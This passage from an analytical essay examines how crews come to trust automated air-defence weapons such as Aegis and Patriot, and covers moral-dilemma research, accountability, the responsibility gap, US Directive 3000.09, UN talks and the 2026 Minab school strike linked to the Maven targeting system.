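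There are no data yet on whether involving soldiers in a system's training helps them predict its failures. A fair test would have one group take part in the training and give another group the same number of hours with the finished system, along with a good written account of its known faults. Both groups would then predict which new cases the system would fail on. If the first group did no better, armed forces could avoid the expense of involving soldiers in the system's training and write better manuals instead.

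### What a crew learns and then loses

Aegis and Patriot crews have something like a handler's knowledge, although they get it from working with a finished system. An operator who has spent years at the same console may know which headland produces false tracks at dusk, how long a display takes to catch up after a turn, and which warning light comes on for no reason. Wood describes tank commanders who feel that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what. Little of this knowledge gets into a manual, partly because it concerns one ship or one piece of equipment and partly because the people who have it may not realise it is worth writing down.

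Some of this knowledge will be wrong. A sailor who once restarted a console just as the weather cleared may teach successors that restarting removes clutter. What some of the crew know may also not reach the people on duty, as with the unreliable IFF on Gettysburg. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready didn't know, or had forgotten, something much simpler that he could have learned from a manual.

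Crews also lose what they learn, because people move on and the software changes. Hawley found that Patriot operators changed jobs before they became proficient. Filipoff writes in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that frequent software updates to Aegis make it hard to keep skills current and can force the Navy to retrain people regularly. He adds that scripted training can hide a decline in technical competence. This is a particular danger after an update, because a crew can still perform a familiar script well even if it no longer knows what the system will do outside it. The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* describes "perpetual development" that has made it hard to see how much Aegis has changed since the 1980s.

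Crew turnover and system updates can together leave sailors with little experience of the version they operate. Suppose that sailors arrive with no experience of the system, stay for three years and leave at evenly spaced times, and that the ship gets a major update every two years. At any moment, sailors have been aboard for 18 months on average. Their experience with the current version, averaged over the two years between updates, is only about nine months, however long the ship has carried Aegis. These numbers are invented, and the calculation understates sailors' experience because many have served on other Aegis ships and most of the system stays the same from one version to the next. But it shows why a crew's experience can be much shorter than the four decades for which the Navy has used Aegis.

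After an update, a veteran may confidently keep checking for the old version's faults. Crew rotation does not cause this problem, because a new sailor usually knows that she is inexperienced. Rewriting the doctrine statements for a new region has the same effect as an update, but to a lesser degree.

Navies and armies could preserve more of this knowledge. Outgoing operators could overlap with their replacements for a few weeks and keep a log of the system's odd behaviour, noting whether a technician ever confirmed the cause. After an update, engineers could replay recorded tracks through the new software and give the crew a list of those whose labels changed. They could also explain each change if the system uses fixed rules, though often not if it uses a learned classifier. Veteran operators would at least see which old habits they had to drop.

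## Morality: trust and the decision to kill

An operator may be able to predict what a weapon will do and know how it works, yet still think it wrong to let the weapon kill by itself. Montgomery therefore counts morality among the sources of trust. If she is right, operators could trust one weapon more than another even if both had identical records of hits and mistakes.

### The moral judgement in a firing threshold

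A weapon can depend on moral judgements without having a conscience. Suppose a system calculates that a track has a probability *p* of being a missile. Letting a missile through would do harm *M*, and shooting down an innocent aircraft would do harm *A*. Firing does less expected harm than waiting if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means that

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If shooting down an innocent aircraft is as bad as failing to shoot down a hostile one, the system should fire when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 50 per cent. If shooting down an innocent aircraft is nine times as bad, the system should fire only when that probability is above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, it would fire under the first threshold but not the second. Engineers can improve the probability estimate, but someone has to decide how bad each mistake is.

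An officer who thinks the second setting is right has good reason to distrust a weapon that uses the first, even if its probabilities are perfectly accurate, because she disagrees with its designers about what it should do. Her trust therefore depends partly on whether she agrees morally with the people who chose the setting.

### Trust in people who refuse to kill

Montgomery's evidence on morality comes from experiments with invented dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading towards five workers, and the only way to save them is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Someone who thinks such killing is wrong whatever the results (a deontological judgement) refuses to push, while someone who judges only by the results (a consequentialist one) pushes.

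Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested how a person's answer to a moral dilemma affects how much others trust them. American participants recruited online read someone's answer, then chose how much of a small sum to send that person. The experimenters would multiply the money, and the recipient would decide how much to return, so sending more was a sign of trust.

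| Dilemma | Participants | Share sent to someone who rejected the killing | Share sent to someone who approved it | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor: flipping a switch drops the stranger onto the track | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch: diverting the trolley kills one worker on another track | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not significant) |
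| Trapped soldier: his leader can kill him to spare him death by torture | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When people rated trustworthiness on a scale instead of sending money, the effect in the footbridge dilemma was larger, at about 1.05. A later experiment with 740 people confirmed the contrast between dilemmas. The difference in rated trustworthiness was 0.89 for the footbridge and 0.05 for the switch.

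Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves sent about as much to someone who refused as to someone who would push, so they were not simply rewarding people who agreed with them. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, a successful one by Bostyn and Roets in 2017.

Montgomery gets the footbridge dilemma backwards. She quotes the finding that people trusted the deontological person more, but explains that person's choice as "[kill one person]". The deontological choice is to refuse to push, which leaves the five workers to die. She also writes that the research did not explore how replacing the push with a mechanical switch would affect trust. The trapdoor experiment tested this, and people still trusted the person who refused.

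Everett and colleagues think the important difference is whether the killing uses someone as a means. In the footbridge and trapdoor dilemmas, the stranger's body stops the trolley, whereas the worker's death in the switch dilemma is a side effect. The soldier begs his leader not to leave him to the torturers, so killing him arguably respects his wishes. People sent more money to someone who would kill the soldier, although they rated that person as less moral. Trust seems to have depended more on whether the person respected the victim than on whether they obeyed a rule against killing.

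Part of the extra trust people place in someone who refuses to kill may come from that person's predictability. In Edge's discussion *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that a consequentialist might decide to break a rule while dealing with you. However, someone who always refuses to kill is just as predictable in the switch dilemma, where refusing earned no extra trust.

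These results have less to do with weapons than Montgomery suggests. Bystanders who die in an attack on a military target usually die as a side effect, as in the switch dilemma, where people did not trust the refuser more. The Patriot and Aegis disasters were not dilemmas of this kind. Nobody decided to sacrifice Flight 655 to save other people, because the ship's crew thought it was an F-14.

### What people expect of robots

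The second part of Montgomery's evidence is that people expect robots to sacrifice one person to save several. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared people's judgements of humans and robots that could sacrifice one person to save four, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which reviews this research, people found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot, and far fewer called it wrong when a robot made it. They blamed humans considerably more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost as much for refraining as for acting.

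Montgomery contrasts this with the greater trust people place in humans who refuse to push. But the experiments used different kinds of dilemma. Scheutz and Malle explain in a related study that the one person's death in the 2015 robot study was a side effect. When they made the death a means of saving the group, people judged the sacrifice worse than inaction for both robots and humans. The robot experiments also measured permissibility and blame rather than trust, and a person may think a robot made the right choice without wanting to depend on it.

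The finding about blame has held up better than the idea that robots follow a separate morality. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and did the reverse for humans. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States placed greater blame on robots that failed to intervene. But the review also cites a finding by Komatsu and colleagues that judgements of wrongness did not differ between humans and robots.

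People care about whom a robot saves as well as how many. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, people judged the robot more favourably for rescuing two.

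*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) is the closest of these experiments to a real military decision. Participants read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, but cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Of those asked about the AI, 72 per cent were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51 per cent of those asked about the drone. Among people willing to make such judgements, more than 80 per cent thought the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three was deciding.

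People blamed the pilot and the machines differently. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a military hierarchy that can justify his choice, and less readily see a machine that way. The agreement about what to do is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison excludes nearly half the people asked about the drone. Those who refused to judge the drone may have been the ones who most objected to letting it decide.

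People can also have a view about which choice a machine should make, yet prefer that it not make the choice at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind. A more accurate weapon would not necessarily remove that objection.

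### Soldiers' objections

Surveys of military personnel have found similar unease. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and a separate sample of civilians. Respondents read a scenario in which either a human-operated drone or an autonomous weapon attacked a vehicle approaching a supply convoy at high speed in a conflict area. Both groups were more anxious about the autonomous weapon and thought it showed less respect for human dignity.

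The samples were small and not representative of the armed forces or the public. The study also defined an autonomous weapon as one whose attack people cannot stop after launch. Aegis and Patriot crews can at least try to halt an engagement in automatic mode, so the Dutch respondents were judging a more extreme kind of weapon. Greater anxiety does not necessarily mean less trust, and the study measured the two as separate values.

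Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a 2019 survey of trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*, 800 took part, and most said they would be unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the most autonomous robots. A trainee might refuse because he thinks it wrong for a machine to kill or because he thinks the machine might shoot him, so this result does not show that the trainees objected on moral grounds.

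The survey also covered concerns that have little to do with a weapon's accuracy. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) use it to discuss respect for military labour and whether cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves. An officer who trusts a robot completely could still dislike its effect on his profession.

A survey could separate moral objections from doubts about performance by asking the same officers whether they would serve with a weapon that makes as many mistakes as a human crew, then half as many, then a tenth as many. Officers who worry about mistakes should become more willing as the number of mistakes falls, while those who object in principle should not.

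### Does killing require a moral agent?

The objection in principle does not depend on how often the weapon errs. Verdiesen and colleagues cite scholars who consider it wrong in itself to let a machine control a person's life or death, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots holds that doing so "crosses a fundamental moral line". As an argument about trust, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Deciding to kill a person is a moral decision.
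2. Only a moral agent (someone who can understand moral reasons and be responsible for acting on them) should make such a decision.
3. A machine is not a moral agent.
4. Nobody should therefore leave the decision to a machine.
5. Operators therefore cannot trust a machine with it.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't apply to much of what Aegis and Patriot do. Most anti-ship and ballistic missiles have nobody on board, so shooting one down is not a decision to kill. The moral risk is that the radar track might be an airliner or a friendly jet. For these systems, the argument is mainly about who may take that risk, which is much smaller over an empty sea than near a busy airport.

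One reply to the second premise is that civilians need protection from wrongful attacks, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Montgomery cites the military ethicist George Lucas, who expects machines to be better than people at being "safe, reliable, and legally compliant" even though they are amoral. If, over many years, human crews would mistakenly shoot down four airliners and an automatic system would shoot down one, requiring a human decision would mean the loss of three more airliners. The passengers would have good reason to prefer the machine, even if it understood nothing about the value of their lives.

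This reply is strong if the machine is more reliable, but it has two weaknesses. First, following the laws of war can require moral judgement. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, which a machine might do well when the choice is between a missile and an airliner. But the principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no sensor can measure what is excessive. Lucas himself says that some moral reasoning is too "fuzzy and ambiguous" to program reliably.

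Second, a moral agent can refuse to follow a bad rule, such as one to fire on every approaching aircraft from Iran, whereas Aegis would carry it out. People can also break good rules out of anger, fear or cruelty, so the ability to disobey does not always protect civilians. Which effect is larger depends on the crew, the rules and the situation, and the dilemma experiments do not compare the two.

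The second premise may also rule out too much. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's conditions for a legitimate decision to kill. The person deciding must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. The captain of Vincennes, who had less than four minutes and was also fighting gunboats, hardly had enough time to deliberate. If Asaro's standard is right, it also counts against many hurried launches in semi-automatic mode, even though a person authorises them.

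Devitt proposes letting people deliberate before the battle. She compares this to an advance care directive, in which a patient decides what treatment to accept if they later cannot choose. After working extensively with an autonomous system in training and trials, a commander would set out what it may do. For very fast systems, a simulation could slow events down so that people could examine each decision. Aegis doctrine statements already work a little like advance directives, because a moral agent writes the rule and the system applies it later.

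The comparison is limited because a patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander decides about strangers who have not consented. An advance decision also covers only situations that the commander foresaw. If a Navy jet with a broken transponder meets the conditions of a rule written for missiles, people have approved the rule, but nobody has considered whether to kill the jet's crew. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

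The third premise holds for Aegis and Patriot. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility include knowledge and the ability to foresee consequences, and a set of if-then rules does not understand what an airliner is. People blame robots in experiments, but this shows how people talk about machines, not that the machines deserve blame. Whether a future AI could be a moral agent is a harder question, but defenders of these weapons need not answer it if they reject the second premise.

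The last step of the argument fails even if the premises are true. "Nobody should leave this decision to a machine" is a claim about permission, and it does not imply that an operator will doubt the machine or would be wrong to expect it to perform well. A captain could be sure that Aegis would identify every track correctly and still think that a person ought to decide. Montgomery also rightly rejects the idea that an amoral machine cannot be trusted. But this is a problem for her theory, because a moral objection might keep a crew from relying on a weapon without lowering their trust in it.

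### From dilemmas to trained operators

Participants in the dilemma experiments are told that the stranger's body will stop the trolley and the five workers will live. An operator rarely has such certainty. Most of her work is deciding what a track is, a problem participants don't face because they are given the facts. Participants also judge as bystanders, whereas an operator must act under orders, with training in the rules of engagement, and may die if she waits too long.

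Training could change moral judgements as well as skill. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public, so the two groups may also judge a drone strike differently. But the Dutch defence staff and civilians had the same concerns about dignity and anxiety, which suggests that military service does not remove such concerns. Neither comparison involved crews who had worked for years with an automated weapon.

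Public judgements can still affect a crew through the laws politicians pass and the orders commanders give. Those judgements can explain why a navy forbids automatic firing, even if they are little evidence of how much its sailors trust the system.

Researchers could test the moral factor with experienced Aegis operators. All the operators would use the same simulated system and see it make the same decisions. The researchers would tell one group that the system's designers had set the firing threshold mainly to protect airliners, and another that they had set it mainly to protect the ship. The researchers would then ask the operators how much they trusted the system and, separately, whether it should be allowed to fire by itself. They would also count how often the operators checked the system's labels. If only the answers about permission differed between the groups, morality would help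 explain how navies use these weapons, but it would not belong in Montgomery's list of what trust depends on.

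## Accountability

Accountability is the last of Montgomery's four factors. A captain may think it right to let a weapon fire by itself but still hesitate, because she will have to answer for whatever it hits. The effect of accountability on trust is hard to isolate, partly because people use the word to mean several different things.

### Answering, blame and liability

Accountability means having to answer to someone who can impose consequences. The loss of Flight 655 shows how it differs from causal responsibility, legal liability and blame. Causal responsibility belongs to everything that helped bring about the outcome, including the badly adjusted IFF console. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. Blame is a judgement that somebody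 did wrong.

Captain Rogers had to explain his actions in an investigation that could have ended his career, so he was accountable for the shooting even though his superiors decided not to punish him. Montgomery uses "held accountable" to mean something closer to "punished". Part of her evidence on accountability comes from experiments on how people blame robots.

She also lists accountability among the factors that trust depends on. But elsewhere she asks what commanders need from a machine before they will accept accountability for its mistakes, and answers "Trust." On this second view, accountability raises the amount of trust a commander needs before relying on the weapon, rather than producing trust.

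### What happened to the people involved

Montgomery writes that no individual operator or decision maker was held accountable for the deaths of 1988 and 2003. A useful comparison is the 1987 attack on the frigate Stark, whose crew failed to defend the ship.

| Incident | Deaths | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | 37 | The Navy reprimanded the captain and the tactical action officer, and both left the service |
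| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | No punishment; the captain later received a medal |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | 2 | The Army cleared the lieutenant in charge |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

After the Vincennes disaster, Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. According to press reports from August 1988, General Crist wanted a mild letter of censure for the ship's air warfare coordinator, but Admiral Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, rejected it. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, not the lower-ranking Meritorious Service Medal that Montgomery reports. The award covered his whole time in command, and its citation did not mention the airliner.

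In the Tornado case, Montgomery quotes the finding that the lieutenant "made the best call with the information she had". The F/A-18 case is less clear. Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry wanted the tactical director to receive a general officer reprimand for not terminating the engagement after launch. Such a reprimand is administrative, not criminal, but it can end an officer's career if it goes into the permanent file. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. He accuses the board of hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

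Montgomery's statement is wrong if the Army issued the reprimand, but it is unclear whether the Army did. Even if it did not, the director had to answer to a board that was willing to recommend punishment. Her statement is accurate only in the narrower sense that none of the three shootings is known to have led to a court-martial.

### Captains who must answer for every shot

Accountability might make commanders keep automated weapons out of automatic mode. It seems natural that someone who will answer for every missile would want to approve each one.

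A captain answers for a launch whether the crew or the system decides to fire. In automatic mode, she answers for having switched it on. If she expected the same treatment for both kinds of mistake, she should choose whichever mode she thought would lead to fewer. Accountability gives her an extra reason to withhold automatic mode only if she expects her superiors to forgive a crew's mistake more readily than a machine's. That expectation is plausible, since "I judged that it was hostile" is a more familiar defence than "I let the computer decide". Researchers could test it by asking officers on mock boards of inquiry to judge identical shootings, half in each mode.

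Accountability can also push a captain towards firing. In the earlier calculation, shooting down an innocent aircraft did harm *A* and letting a missile through did harm *M*. Suppose that the captain also expects a personal penalty *a* for the first mistake and *m* for the second. She will then prefer to fire when *p*, the probability that the track is a missile, satisfies

*p* > (*A* + *a*) / (*A* + *a* + *M* + *m*).

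If the two harms are equal and there are no penalties, the threshold is 50 per cent. If she faces a penalty for shooting down an innocent aircraft, and the penalty matters twice as much to her as the harm itself, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. If the same penalty is instead for failing to stop a missile, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

Any captain who entered the Persian Gulf in 1988 knew that the captain of the Stark had lost his career for failing to defend his ship, and so had a reason to shoot early. Nobody can say how much this influenced Rogers, but it shows that greater accountability does not necessarily make commanders more cautious, because its effect depends on which mistake they expect to be held accountable for.

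### Crews who expect no consequences

Montgomery's own worry is the opposite one, that military personnel who believe they are shielded from the consequences of using an automated weapon may have less incentive to reduce its risks. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver takes less care because she has insurance.

The comparison with insurance is weak for weapon crews, because a Patriot operator who expects no punishment still has strong reasons not to kill an allied pilot. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 held its fire against 15 apparent missiles the next day, long before any board could have recommended a reprimand. The mistake alone seems to have made the officers careful.

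Moral hazard better explains the behaviour of people further from the decision to fire. It could help explain why nobody corrected the Patriot fault that testers had already found. Officials who buy software, shorten courses or file test reports seldom see the results of their decisions, which may come years later, after they have moved to other jobs. They are also harder to hold to account, because an inquiry usually starts with the people who fired and works backwards.

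Montgomery also needs to explain why the Navy stayed so cautious. If the lack of punishment after 1988 had made crews careless, they should have become more willing to use automatic mode, but her interviewees in 2019 would allow it only in mortal danger. Captains may have expected harsher treatment than Rogers received, or the Navy's rules may have mattered more than their expectations.

### People who must justify their accuracy

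Accountability could also make operators check a machine more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000).

They had measured the problem a year earlier with a computer task modelled on flying. Students kept a target centred while they watched several gauges, and some had an automated aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

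In the 2000 experiment, the researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than participants who did not have to justify anything. Making people accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. A commander who holds her crew accountable mainly for speed therefore cannot expect them to check more.

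The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In an earlier, similar experiment, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible for their passengers that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. Feeling accountable may also not have caused the extra checking, because careful people might both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

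Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) helps explain why results differ. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know and who cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. People who already know what the audience wants tend to give that answer, and those who learn they are accountable only after deciding tend to defend their decision.

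Few of these conditions would have held for a sailor on Vincennes. He knew that his captain expected an attack, and any inquiry would come after the missiles had been fired. It would be better for officers to review a sample of identifications after every watch, including uneventful ones, and ask operators how they reached them. Operators would then know in advance that they would have to explain their reasoning, and knowledge of a disaster would not bias the reviewers.

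These experiments measured checking and errors rather than trust, so they show at most that accountability influences reliance. Accountability could affect trust indirectly, because an operator who checks more often learns more about how often the system is wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody could fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Andreas Matthias (2004) called this problem *The Responsibility Gap* in a paper on machines that learn. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. Together, they suggest the following reasoning:

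1. Armies may fight only in ways that leave someone who can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. People can fairly be held responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
3. The designers of a weapon that learns or chooses its own targets cannot foresee and control everything it does, especially after it leaves their hands.
4. The commander who sends it out cannot either, because the weapon chooses the target.
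5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

The second and fourth premises overlook responsibility for taking a risk. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 200 launches, and a commander who knows this launches 200 of them. She cannot foresee which launch will go wrong, but she should expect about one mistake, and she can fairly be held responsible for deciding that one mistake was acceptable. Sparrow considers this reply and accepts that commanders are responsible for shells that go astray, but he thinks holding them responsible becomes less fair as a weapon's actions depend more on its own choices.

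Sparrow is right that the commander deserves less blame if nobody could have told her about the risk. But if nobody knew the error rate because nobody had tested the weapon properly, the people who approved it were reckless. The difficult case is a well-tested weapon that a careful commander uses in suitable conditions and that still attacks civilians for reasons no one could have foreseen. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths like this, as when a hidden defect makes a bomb's guidance fail, and people usually call them accidents. Defenders of the argument have to explain why someone must answer for a machine's mistaken choice but not for a hidden defect.

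Another reply is that a state can be held responsible for its weapons even when no person can. Under the laws of war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. Compensation can help the victims' families, but it gives an operator little reason to check a radar track when it comes eight years later, as it did for Iran Air Flight 655.

The argument does not apply well to Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed rules and do not learn. Designers and crews could in principle have foreseen most of what these systems did, yet few people suffered consequences, because too many had contributed. The Tornado's loss, for example, had causes ranging from Patriot's software to the aircraft's own transponder. Each person could truthfully say that the aircraft would probably have survived if somebody else had done better. Better record-keeping and wider inquiries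 could narrow this practical gap in accountability, but could do little about a gap that comes from the nature of the machine.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

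The proposed reprimand for the Patriot director fits Elish's description well, since the radar had produced the false track and he had not meant his order to launch anything. The Vincennes case does not fit, because the Navy protected the ship's captain and crew. Elish has identified something that can happen to operators, but these cases do not show that it usually does.

An operator who expects to be blamed for the system's mistakes has good reason to avoid using it, but she may instead follow it too readily. Suppose the system labels a track hostile and she doubts the label. If she follows it and is wrong, she can tell the inquiry that she did what the system and her training indicated. If she overrides it and a missile hits the ship, she has to justify relying on her own judgement. Accountability can therefore encourage automation bias when following the system is easier to defend. To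 prevent this, inquiries would have to treat a reasonable decision to override the system as leniently as a reasonable decision to follow it.

### Making decisions in advance

Devitt wants commanders to deliberate before the battle, partly so that someone stays responsible for what a fast weapon does. They would record their decisions in a document she calls an advance control directive. The directive relies on a distinction between control and command. Control requires a person to direct the system as it acts, while a person in command can remain responsible without directing it constantly.

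Besides speed, Devitt has in mind that ordinary supervision breaks down when one person has many systems to watch at once, or when a system does so little for so long that nobody stays alert. For a slow system, such as one on a long underwater patrol, the simulation would speed events up instead of slowing them down.

Besides knowledge and foresight, her conditions for moral responsibility include being free from coercion and capable of making the decision. Legal responsibility also requires that the person directs the system's activities and is accountable for its behaviour. A directive could help to meet these conditions by giving the commander time to learn and deliberate. It would also give investigators a record of what the commander had authorised.

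Devitt treats trust between people and AI in military operations as a kind of contract, in which trusting the system means believing it will keep to the agreed terms. This makes trust easier to check, since an investigator can compare what the weapon did with what the written directives allowed. But she acknowledges that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, so directives do not close the responsibility gap in those cases.

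A signature could also turn the commander into one of Elish's crumple zones. If she has two days to approve a 200-page directive and her superiors expect her to sign, signing makes her the person to blame without giving her much control. The same could happen to a ship's new captain who inherits doctrine statements from the last one. A useful test is whether the person who signs can refuse, or ask for more trials, without harming her career.

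### American policy and the UN talks

The main American policy is still Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". This judgment can include decisions about where, when, how and why to use a weapon, so a person does not necessarily have to approve each shot.

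Firlej and Taeihagh point out that the United States avoided the word "control". An American delegation to the UN argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the system's recommendations exercises little judgement, even if she controls every launch. Some semi-automatic engagements fit this description.

People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the laws of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks, because these systems target objects such as missiles. Aegis and Patriot are therefore largely exempt from the review when used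 as designed.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in spring 2026. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, to notify Congress of waivers, and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These rules make the Pentagon more accountable to Congress, but do not establish who should answer for a particular mistake.

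ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exclude defensive systems that have to act immediately. Five seconds is long enough to read about 20 words or notice that a target identified as a missile is climbing, but too short to find out whether a building's database entry is out of date.

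International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Montgomery, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked work on a ban in 2018. In 2019, the treaty's member states endorsed a principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but did not specify which humans should bear it. A group of government experts later received a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text, and states would still have to ratify any agreement. No treaty written specifically for autonomous weapons was in force by December 2026.

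### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from 157 to more than 170.

There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images, social media posts and verified videos to establish that a precision weapon hit the school at about the same time as attacks on a neighbouring naval base. Just Security adds that video showed an American-made Tomahawk missile striking the base, and that no other country in the war was known to operate Tomahawks. A preliminary military inquiry reportedly reached the same conclusion.

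The military also used AI in the wider campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials described using the Maven Smart System to identify important targets and help choose weapons. Maven began as a drone-footage project in 2017, but Palantir's software now combines images, radar data and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan a strike in minutes. Anthropic's model Claude summarises documents within Maven. Because Maven does not launch missiles, people remain responsible for approving targets, and the rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 largely do not apply to it.

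Maven's role in the attack on the school is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school.

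Later reports gave the software a larger role in the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. It also reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

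These accounts may be compatible. If analysts had listed the school as part of a military compound, Maven could have recommended it without any fault in its software. The original error would be human, but people might be less likely to question an old entry when a program presents it as a current recommendation. To establish whether that happened, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, who saw it and whether the site would have been on the first day's list without Maven.

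Reports also differ on whether warnings went unseen or were ignored. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst's note about changes at the site went unseen because computer systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings in the targeting platform to re-verify old intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since a general warning about old data differs from a note about one building. The difference matters for accountability because someone who ignores a warning is easier to blame than someone who never receives it.

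If CNN's sources are right, the case resembles the condition in the Skitka experiments in which people were accountable for something other than accuracy. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Careful checking can still be possible at that pace, because many people can work in parallel and much of the review takes place beforehand. In a hypothetical example, 100 reviewers working 12 hours each could spend 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while ten reviewers would have about seven minutes per target. Cuts to the staff who check for civilian harm could therefore matter as much as the speed of the software.

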